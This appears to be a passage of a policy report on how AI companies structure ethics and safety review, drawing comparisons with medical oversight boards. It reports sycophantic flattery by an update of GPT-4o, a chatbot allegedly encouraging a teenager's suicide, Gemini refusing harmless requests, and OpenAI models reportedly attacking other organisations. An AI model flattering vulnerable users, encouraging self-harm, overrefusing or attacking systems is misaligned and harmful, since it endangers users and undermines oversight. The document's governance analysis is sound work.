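OpenAI then chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

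OpenAI had formally taken responsibility for flattery by including a rule against it in its Model Spec. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The experienced model designers who tested the model came closest to spotting the problem, but they could only advise. In its review, OpenAI attributes the final decision only to "we".

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its expert testers. This seems right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. If the testers had also felt that the five earlier updates were slightly off, all of which went ahead, OpenAI would have learned very little from their unease in April. It hasn't published how often its testers complain.

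The user trial was a worse guide than it looked, and any trial of this kind would have the same problem. Suppose 10,000 people try the update and ten of them are in a mental state where constant agreement is dangerous. If the other 9,990 enjoy the praise, the average rating rises. The ten may well rate the update highly too, because a person in a manic episode is unlikely to give a low rating to a chatbot that praises his plans.

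OpenAI responded by promising to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It also added tests for flattery. None of these changes required moving anyone to a different team.

### Emotional reliance and self-harm

According to the same review, OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work hadn't yet become part of the launch process. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published some of that research in March 2025, after a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. An IRB had approved the trial, but no such board reviewed the April update, which went to about 500 million people.

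In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in how to end his life. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the chatbot gave him links to expert help, but also advice and encouragement to kill himself. His parents also say that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI the same month, four of them over suicides.

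If the figure in the complaint is right, a classifier had flagged the messages, but a company can hardly be said to know something that no employee has read. Ethics and safety staff would almost certainly have agreed about what to do for a suicidal teenager, though getting the case to any of them was harder.

OpenAI had also been testing its models in conversations that were too short. It had long checked how they answered single questions about suicide, but such tests could not reveal failures that appeared only after many messages. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A model might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

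In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

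These figures can't show how much harm ChatGPT causes. Around 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in any year, so a product this popular will have many suicidal users whatever it does. Like the pooled deaths in the heart-failure trial, the estimates lack a comparison group. Some of the 1.2 million may be alive because the chatbot persuaded them to call someone. The estimates do show that the problem was big enough to consider in launch decisions. OpenAI committed to doing so that month, about six months after the flattering update, when it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

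OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026 to apply stricter settings to teenagers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it. It appointed a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing, which can only advise.

One decision in this period involved a real conflict between ethics and safety. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, citing how private conversations with ChatGPT are. The next month Altman announced a different rule for teenagers. If a user under 18 was thinking of suicide, the company would try to reach the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Calling a teenager's parents may save her life, but it may also teach other teenagers not to tell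 the chatbot anything, or put a girl at risk from the parent she was complaining about. More testing won't settle how to weigh those outcomes, so someone has to have the job of deciding.

### Meta's chatbot rules

At Meta, by contrast, the people responsible for judging a harm seem to have approved it. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which gave staff and contractors rules for what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed the chatbots to produce false information if they labelled it as untrue, and to write arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

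*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, says that Meta's "legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist" approved the rules, according to the document itself. The story doesn't name the ethicist or say whether that person read the passages about children, objected to them or had the power to refuse.

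Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. The company removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta already banned content that sexualises children, but admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had questioned were still in place, and Meta declined to share the revised document.

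If Stone is right about the ban, Meta had two sets of rules that contradicted each other, and several departments signed the wrong one. This is more likely when many people sign a long document. A lawyer at Meta may have checked the passages on defamation and assumed that the ethicist had checked the ones on children, while the ethicist approved the general principles and assumed that product staff would write sensible examples, though this is a guess. The reviewers may instead have read the passages and thought them acceptable, which would be much worse.

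Meta had reason to look carefully at its chatbots. A later letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office notes that he had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about them in September 2023. The letter also cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

Outsiders got a faster response. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters story, according to PPC Land. Meta then changed its chatbots so they would not discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, The Decoder reports. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

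### Two responsible goals that collided

An older case at Google involved a conflict within responsibility work. Image generators had a record of showing doctors as white men and cleaners as women, so Google tuned its Gemini model to show a range of people. In February 2024, users found that Gemini also did this when they asked for German soldiers from the 1940s or America's founding fathers. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and didn't restore the feature until that August.

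Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the failure, described two faults. The tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Fairness and historical accuracy are both ordinary goals for a responsible AI team. They conflict only if the model isn't set up to distinguish requests that leave room for a range of people, such as "a doctor", from requests that call for historical accuracy, such as "a German soldier in 1943".

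Combining Google's ethics and safety teams wouldn't have helped, since frontier safety staff had no particular reason to test pictures of soldiers. A tester with a list of historical prompts would have found the fault in an afternoon. Pichai still promised staff "structural changes," better launch procedures and better tests, and two months later he moved the responsible AI teams into DeepMind.

### Was organisation to blame?

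People who want to reorganise AI companies can cite these cases, but they also have simpler explanations. Companies want products that people enjoy, can't act on what they don't measure, and sometimes make bad decisions.

Commercial pressure could explain much of the record. OpenAI trained its model partly on what users liked and then released it because they liked it. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg had pushed for more engaging chatbots. Commercial pressure may also explain what the safety frameworks leave out. Hardly any paying customers want help with nerve gas, so a company loses little by blocking it, whereas warmth and agreement help bring people back to a chatbot. But commercial pressure can't explain everything, because OpenAI also tracks hacking and AI research, two abilities that customers pay a lot for, and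 Google had nothing to gain from inaccurate pictures of soldiers.

Missing measurements explain the OpenAI cases better. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and no adequate one for long conversations about suicide, though it was able to add a flattery test soon after the failure. Companies tend to build tests for the dangers they have made somebody responsible for. When Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for it, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI's researchers had been measuring emotional reliance before the flattering update, but the launch process had no way to take their results into account. So a test is often missing because of how the company divides the work.

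OpenAI itself said its April 2025 launch was "the wrong call". It had the testers' warnings and could have waited. Still, the rules made the mistake more likely. A failed safety test would have blocked the launch automatically, while a tester who was uneasy about the model's personality had to persuade the company to hold back despite good numbers.

That is an organisational cause, but it has more to do with who can stop a release and who has access to information than with who reports to whom. If OpenAI had put its ethics and safety staff under one manager but still not counted personality problems as a reason to block a release, the update would probably have gone out on the same day. Meta's failure is harder to blame on organisation. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist had reviewed its rules, which is roughly what a reformer would have asked for, yet the passages about children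 stayed in until a reporter contacted the company.

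## How well does the comparison with medicine fit AI companies?

An IRB and a monitoring board protect the same people, such as the 400 patients in the heart-failure trial, from needless harm. They differ mainly in when they work and what they can see. The ethics and frontier safety staff at an AI company often focus on protecting different people. Ethics staff may worry about a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly, and safety staff about a city that someone might attack with a pathogen. Much of medicine's trouble came from poor handovers between stages of review, but the ethics and safety teams aren't successive stages of one review.

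This is the biggest problem in arguing from IRBs and DSMBs to AI companies, but it is much worse for some harms than for others, because medicine sometimes divides its reviews by kind of harm and AI companies sometimes divide theirs by stage.

### Medicine's reviewers for outsiders

In gene therapy, a biosafety committee protects people who aren't in the trial. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it must have at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the local community. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* distinguishes biosafety, which prevents accidents, from biosecurity, which keeps pathogens away from people who would misuse them.

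Frontier safety is much like the work of a biosafety committee. A model that escapes its developers' control resembles a laboratory leak, and a model that helps a terrorist resembles a stolen pathogen. For severe dangers, the relationship between an IRB and a biosafety committee is therefore a better guide than the one between an IRB and a monitoring board. The most relevant history comes from gene therapy, where several bodies reviewed the same trial and one could undo a safety condition set by another without telling it.

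Medicine hasn't settled where the IRB's job ends. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal research rules mention only risks to research subjects, and that writers disagree about whether IRBs should consider anyone else. For example, a man in an epilepsy trial might have a seizure while driving and hit a cyclist who isn't in the trial. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, the US health department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) recommends that IRBs identify and try to reduce risks to people like the cyclist, and argues that worries about "mission creep" don't justify ignoring them.

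### AI harms that fit the medical pairing

The comparison with IRBs and monitoring boards fits quite well when a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the chatbot may say, as an IRB would, and somebody has to watch what happens when millions of teenagers use it, as a monitoring board would. Both are trying to prevent suicides. If Adam Raine's parents are right that nobody acted on his flagged messages, OpenAI was like a trial that collects injury reports but has no board to review them.

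| Harm from AI | Who suffers it | Closest medical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Users | IRB and monitoring board |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Mostly people who never used the model | IRB and biosafety committee |
| A hiring tool rejects disabled applicants | People whom the tool's buyer is judging | No close match |

Hiring tools have no close match in medicine because the employer who buys the tool and the applicant it could harm have different interests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes this point about employers, banks and police. They often use AI on people who don't know about it, whereas a patient knows that she is taking a pill.

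### Two studies of the research divide

AI companies divide their work by kind of harm partly because they hire from research fields that are divided the same way. Two studies have tried to measure how separate those fields are, one using co-authorship and the other using the papers' content.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers and used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 about safety or ethics. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83% of links were between people in the same field, compared with about half if people had ignored field when choosing co-authors.

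The method exaggerates this gap somewhat. Roytburg and Miller inferred each author's field from that author's papers, including joint ones. When a fairness researcher writes a safety paper with a safety researcher, that paper makes the fairness researcher look more like a safety researcher, so the study may count some cross-field work as within-field work. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the field labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem, because shuffled labels don't depend on who wrote which papers.

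They also report that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is probably due to some professors having a great many co-authors. The number of steps between researchers is better evidence of distance. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels, so the fields are farther apart than chance would make them, but not dramatically.

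Roytburg and Miller suspect that two complaints keep AI ethics and AI safety research apart. Ethics researchers object that speculation about human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Engineers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, which came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sort the papers into four "modes of engagement":

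- Disengagement: the paper ignores the other field or mentions it only in passing (95.4% of papers).
- Compartmentalised coexistence: it puts the other field's concerns beside its own without examining the tensions between them (72 papers).
- Critical bridging: it faces the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together (59 papers).
- Radical confrontation: it tries to discredit the other field (32 papers).

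Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but the counts were small, at about 26 papers against six. The classification is also shaky. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If 2% of the roughly 3,300 they didn't check belonged in the three rarer groups, those groups would grow from 163 papers to about 230.

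The study's account of what the fields share is probably more useful than its counts. Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. Their work overlaps most on which values a model should follow, and hardly at all on technical robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with defences of this kind, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. If company staff are like these researchers, ethics and safety staff would find it easiest to work together on how a model should behave, and hardest on security.

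Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five areas for joint work:

1. what a test of an AI system can and can't prove;
2. safeguards that interfere with one another;
3. who should control openly released models;
4. dangers that arise when many AI systems interact;
5. public oversight of the race between developers.

Safeguards that interfere with each other are the most practical of these for a company. One paper they cite reports that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. If one team measures only toxicity and another measures only bias, the first would consider such a method a success and the second might not know what caused the new bias.

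### From authors to company teams

Neither study examined how companies work internally. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and industry reports, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding or relations between the two communities. Authorship data can give a company some idea of whom it can hire and how many of those hires will have worked with the other community, but it can't show who sees test results before a launch or who can delay the launch.

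A company's publications don't always reflect how it is organised. OpenAI had published research on emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't use that research. Google's responsibility team covers both weapons and effects on users, even if its biologists and psychologists have never written a paper together. A manager can also put two people in the same meeting tomorrow, whereas a research field may take years to change its habits. The studies are weak evidence about how separate company teams are, and they can't show whether merging them would work.

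### Who makes a company listen?

An IRB's power comes from the law, whereas AI companies mostly write their own review rules and can rewrite them.

US research law covers very little of what AI companies do. According to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, a study needs no IRB review if it takes place outside a university, has no federal money and doesn't concern a product that the FDA or the EPA oversees. A company that tries out a friendlier chatbot on a million people will usually meet all three conditions. This resembles the Keystone dispute on a larger scale. The gap in the law helps explain why an IRB reviewed OpenAI's small trial with MIT but not the update that made its chatbot flatter users.

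Drug law also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with AI, where as of 2024 the authorities mostly acted after someone had complained of harm. It adds that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, because the company needs its approval, and much less afterwards. If governments want to copy the FDA, a right to investigate chatbots after launch would give them only the weaker part of its power.

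Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the differences go deeper than regulation. At least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt thought such principles have some effect in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks:

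1. A common aim. Doctors have a duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies' main duty is to their shareholders.
2. A professional history. Medicine has built up detailed accounts of what a good doctor does, often after scandals.
3. Tested ways to turn principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases.
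4. Accountability. Patients can sue, and a doctor can lose her licence.

He also cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of conduct makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and builds it into its culture.

This argument works better for a doctor treating a patient than for medical research, which produced IRBs and monitoring boards. The company testing the heart-failure drug has shareholders too, and a doctor who needs more people for a trial has a reason other than a patient's health to enrol her. Tuskegee's doctors belonged to a profession with an old and detailed code, but it did not prevent the study. Mittelstadt accepts that private companies develop many treatments, but replies that strict regulation protects patients from the pursuit of profit. If he is right, regulation is the most important support, and a government can create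 it much faster than a profession can build centuries of tradition.

In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, Véliz takes a more hopeful view of the same history. Medical ethics didn't fully develop until the 1970s, when scandals such as Tuskegee and inventions such as the mechanical ventilator forced doctors to face questions they had no training to answer. Véliz thinks technology companies have reached a similar point, and recommends that they adopt codes of ethics, set up ethics committees and respect people's autonomy.

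The committee Véliz describes would do more than an IRB. It would advise staff, write policy, block grossly unethical projects and monitor the others after launch. Its members would have secure jobs and would include a technologist, an ethicist, a lawyer, a risk expert and a member of the public. Including a risk expert and monitoring products after launch would partly merge ethics with safety, though Véliz doesn't discuss whether the two should be separate.

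In less clear-cut cases the committee would only advise, and an executive who ignored its advice would bear more of the blame if things went wrong. This works on doctors because a court or a medical board may hold them responsible. Inside an AI company, the executive may answer only to a chief executive who also wanted the launch. Hospital ethics committees are also a less encouraging model than Véliz suggests, since the typical US hospital's ethics service handles about three cases a year. She acknowledges that the digital world is more political than medicine and more dominated by private interests.

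Both writers favour licensing, and Mittelstadt would start with people who develop high-risk systems. A licence can help an employee refuse an order, because losing the licence would harm her more than losing one job. But hundreds of people may work on a model, and Mittelstadt points out that its faults can rarely be traced to one of them. It might be more practical to license only the few people who sign off on a launch.

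*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that developers design chatbots as "digital fiduciaries", which could give AI companies a counterpart to the patient in medicine. A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally towards another person because he is in a position to take advantage of her, as a doctor is with a patient. This duty helps with the problem of the flattering chatbot, since a loyal adviser wouldn't praise a manic person's plans just to keep him as a customer. It helps less with the logging proposal, because the company would owe loyalty to the ten thousand innocent users whose conversations its reviewers want to open, but would still have to protect strangers from the attackers.

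Principles may also do more than Mittelstadt allows, by slowly changing what people in a profession consider normal. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, which Véliz quotes, called for "prompt and implicit" obedience from patients. Under the modern code, they may refuse any treatment. But the change took more than a century, and scandals and new laws helped bring it about.

### Consent from people nobody has met

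The doctors in the heart-failure trial know all 400 patients by name. They can explain the risks, get signed consent and call everyone back if the drug turns out to be dangerous. A chatbot's users click to accept its terms, and the company may not know which of them are children. People whom a user deceives or harasses with the chatbot's help have not agreed to any terms.

Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem when they study huge sets of records. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* sets out proposals for IRBs to review such studies even when nobody recruits participants or handles identifiable data, and to audit them from planning to publication. Reviewers can still ask who might get hurt, who may see the data and whether the study treats a particular group unfairly. This kind of review is worth copying, but it can't fully replace consent. IRBs can waive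 consent only when the risk is minimal, so a chatbot that advises suicidal people wouldn't qualify for a waiver.

### A product that keeps changing

The protocol for the heart-failure trial specifies one drug, one kind of patient and one main question. AI built for a single task can be almost as well defined. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators of a credit-scoring system know what it should predict and what information it will receive, and can repeat each other's tests. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages, because the same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and fix software. Tests of its general reasoning ability may reveal little about how well it does any of these tasks.

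Wang and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate uses and their effects instead of the model, and the AI Now Institute likewise thinks FDA-style review works best for a finished application. This makes sense for a hiring tool but works less well for weapons, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous regardless of which product uses it.

A drug's uses aren't completely fixed either, since doctors may prescribe it for conditions that no trial tested, but a trained person has at least considered the patient. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and others as a second line of defence when regulators haven't been careful enough. There is usually nobody in that role between a chatbot and its user.

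Speed is another problem. The UK allows up to 37 days to review a drug trial even when nobody has questions, whereas OpenAI released its flattering update and began to withdraw it within five days. If a company changes its model every few weeks, fully reviewing each change would create a permanent backlog. But a company can reverse an update for every user in about a day, so many mistakes do less harm than they would with a drug. Reversing an update doesn't help if someone has already died, or if the company has published the model for anyone to download.

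AI companies also have one large advantage over medicine, because they can observe far more people. Suppose OpenAI gives an update to a million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the old model. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of 0.15%, about 1,500 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Chance would typically make the two groups differ by about √(1,500 + 1,500) ≈ 55 people. If the update raised the number by 10%, to 1,650, the difference would be nearly three times that, and a monitoring team would probably notice it within a week. The software that detects these conversations would have to work equally well on both models, and someone would have to be assigned to check the results. The company would also have run an experiment on a million people without asking them, which is the kind of practice an IRB exists to question.

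Medicine's strongest reason for separating safety monitoring from ethics review is the need to keep interim results secret from doctors who might act on them. This reason mostly doesn't apply to AI companies, because most AI launches involve no such doctors. AI companies do need to keep the contents of their tests secret. If the people training a model know the exact questions in a biological weapons test, they may teach it to refuse those questions without making it any safer. But that is a reason to separate testers from trainers, and an ethicist could work with the testers without compromising the tests.

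### Which lessons carry over

These medical lessons apply to AI companies with little change:

- Decide before a launch which results would stop or reverse it, as a monitoring board does in its charter.
- Give people who find a danger a way to reach someone other than the manager who wants to launch.
- Make somebody responsible for checking, after the launch, whether the assumptions behind the approval were right.
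- Choose what to review by how risky it is, whether or not anyone calls it research.
- Employ enough reviewers, which the University of Pennsylvania and the UK's drug regulator both failed to do.

These need changing first:

- Consent can still work for small studies and opt-in features. For everything else, companies need limits on what they may do to users who never really agreed.
- Reviewers can't approve a fixed protocol for a general-purpose model. They can approve a range of uses and say which changes need a new review.
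- An AI company's ethics staff, unlike an IRB, have to consider long-range effects on society, and people who never use the product.
- Biosafety committees include members from the local community. A chatbot has no local community, so a company would have to choose outsiders from the groups most at risk, such as teenagers' parents or people with mental illness.

These don't transfer:

- The secrecy of interim results, as a reason to keep ethics and safety apart.
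- Reliance on doctors to catch what the reviewers missed.
- A safety body that can only advise. Drug companies rarely ignore their monitoring boards, partly because they will later need the FDA's approval. An AI company's safety team may have nobody like that behind it.

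## Which structures have been proposed, and how would each handle a launch?

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published several detailed designs for reviewing AI projects, and governments have since adopted parts of them. Anyone who designs such a review must decide early whether the reviewers should work among the engineers or apart from them.

### The case for working inside development

One argument for embedding reviewers is that they can raise problems early. A company building a companion chatbot that remembers its users has to choose early whether to store each conversation separately or combine them into one profile. If a user regrets telling the chatbot about an abortion, she can delete that conversation if it was stored separately, but in a combined profile the information may already have shaped a dozen summaries of her, and nobody can cleanly remove it. An embedded ethicist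 could point this out in the first week, before fixing it would require rebuilding the product.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made a different argument in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* in May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. He wrote that a separate safety team tends to become an internal regulator. Engineers start to see it as an opponent and discount its warnings, even when they are correct. The team also sees too little of a complex system and may fall back on policing compliance. Ball thinks such policing contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

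Ball adds that safety work and capability work are often hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made ChatGPT useful enough for a mass market.

He concedes that some central oversight is essential, so he objects only to companies that rely entirely on a separate team. A reader commented on the article that Superalignment researched how to control powerful models and was never a watchdog. That seems right, and it weakens the case for breaking up that team, because researchers who join a product group will probably spend their time on this year's product.

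Ball's main historical examples are the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents. He says safety teams raised concerns before both, and managers ignored them partly because they treated safety as a formality. But the people who argued against launching Challenger in January 1986 were engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets. They knew the faulty seals better than anyone, and their own managers overruled them. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call about the launch. The investigators of both accidents concluded that safety staff needed more independence. The Challenger commission recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA, and the Columbia investigators wanted safety staff whose funding didn't depend on the shuttle programme.

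### The case for independence

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and they want to see it released. A company may have promised to pause if its safeguards fall short, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate. An engineer with five ambiguous test results can, without lying, give the model the benefit of the doubt each time.

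Recent reports about OpenAI support this. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The workers say OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

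The two employees were already close enough to see the problem, which is what embedding is supposed to provide. They lacked the power to stop the tests, and independence alone wouldn't have given it to them. Outside security researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and they say the company at first disregarded them too. The researchers didn't care about OpenAI's release dates, but they had no authority over the company.

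Independent reviewers also know less. An outside auditor may lack context, and the company may be unwilling to share its most sensitive projects. Managers can also find informal ways to influence a team that doesn't report to them. Even so, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether such audits work.

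Embedding ethics and safety work in the development team helps most early in a product's design, while independence helps most when someone has to reject the product. Most of the detailed designs therefore leave the daily work with the developers and add a more independent check.

### An ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) proposes one such check. The board could advise the company's directors, interpret the company's ethics principles and hear from whistleblowers, among other things. For launches, it could act like an IRB that considers safety and ethics in general, not only the protection of research subjects. Its remit would therefore be merged, even if the company's own ethics and safety teams stayed separate.

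The board's power depends on its legal form. If it is a separate organisation, the company can agree by contract to be bound by its decisions. The board still couldn't physically prevent a launch, and a company that expected to earn a billion dollars from the chatbot might release it anyway and pay whatever penalty the contract set. An internal board could more easily learn what is going on, but managers could ignore or disband it.

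Earlier boards were short-lived or troubled. Google shut down an outside advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of the members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Axon then paused the project. The resignations worked where ordinary advice had not, but the members who left could not resign again over a later project.

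A board may meet too rarely to review every launch. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and Google's council planned four. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would launch several times between meetings. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a permanent "deployment committee" could review releases, which would help if its members had enough time. They also warn that other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

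When they wrote, the only ethics board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and doesn't approve AI models. Since then, AI companies have mostly set up committees of their own directors or outside advisory panels. None of the five companies compared earlier has published a rule that lets an outside ethics board veto a launch.

### Three lines of defence

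Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed that AI companies do the same:

1. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks.
2. Specialists in areas such as risk and law help them, and also challenge them.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors instead of to management.

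For example, the chatbot's developers might report that it responds safely to suicidal users in 98% of test conversations. A specialist in the second line asks why none of the test conversations is longer than ten messages. The auditor later checks whether anyone lengthened them, and tells the directors if nobody did.

Schuett hopes that this structure would reveal gaps, including dangers that two teams each assume the other is handling. Emotional reliance on chatbots may have been one such gap. However, he is wary of making existing ethics and safety teams part of the second line, noting that they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He would mostly expand the risk, legal and compliance teams instead. This advice suits a company poorly if only its ethics and safety teams understand emotional reliance.

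The third line, internal audit, matters most for independence. Directors usually work part-time and learn about risks from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor can tell them how far to trust those executives' reports. The auditor normally examines the company's methods instead of approving each product, so someone else still needs the authority to stop a launch. Schuett also mentions that auditors could check whether a company follows its own ethics principles, which would extend their work beyond severe risks.

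In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who had heard of the model said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and that specialists in the second line may see only what the first line shows them. Internal auditors can also become too friendly with managers, and few people know both auditing and AI.

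In 2023, Schuett found no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had its own internal audit function, although large technology companies such as Google's parent did. Since then, rule-makers have adopted much of the idea of internal audit, at least for severe risks.

### Review as a condition of funding

Stanford University tried a third design, the Ethics and Society Review, on research instead of products. The review covered the long-range effects on society that IRBs leave aside. Researchers applying for certain AI grants had to describe how their project might harm society or particular groups and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from different fields then discussed the statement with them and could ask for changes. The researchers received no money until they completed the review.

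In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, published results from its first year. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. AI companies usually divide these subjects among different teams.

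These results are an encouraging sign that researchers will cooperate with ethics review, which they often resent. They don't show that the review prevented any harm. The study had no comparison group, and researchers might say that a review influenced them even if they changed only one paragraph. The panel also relied on researchers to describe their projects honestly, and it didn't monitor products in use, which a company would need to do.

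A company could copy the timing by withholding computing power until a product team had written its statement. This would bring in independent reviewers early, when embedded reviewers are usually thought to have the advantage. But a product team is under much more pressure to play down the danger than a professor with a small grant is.

### What the rules require now

The EU, California and the White House have all asked AI companies for particular kinds of internal oversight.

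| Rules | Internal structure | Main harms covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Clear responsibilities for managing, monitoring, checking and overseeing risks, with enough staff and money | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other large-scale risks a company identifies | Voluntary way of meeting a binding law |
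| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety framework that covers internal governance; anonymous reporting channel for staff | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal team, outside auditor, independent board committee | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems | Voluntary |

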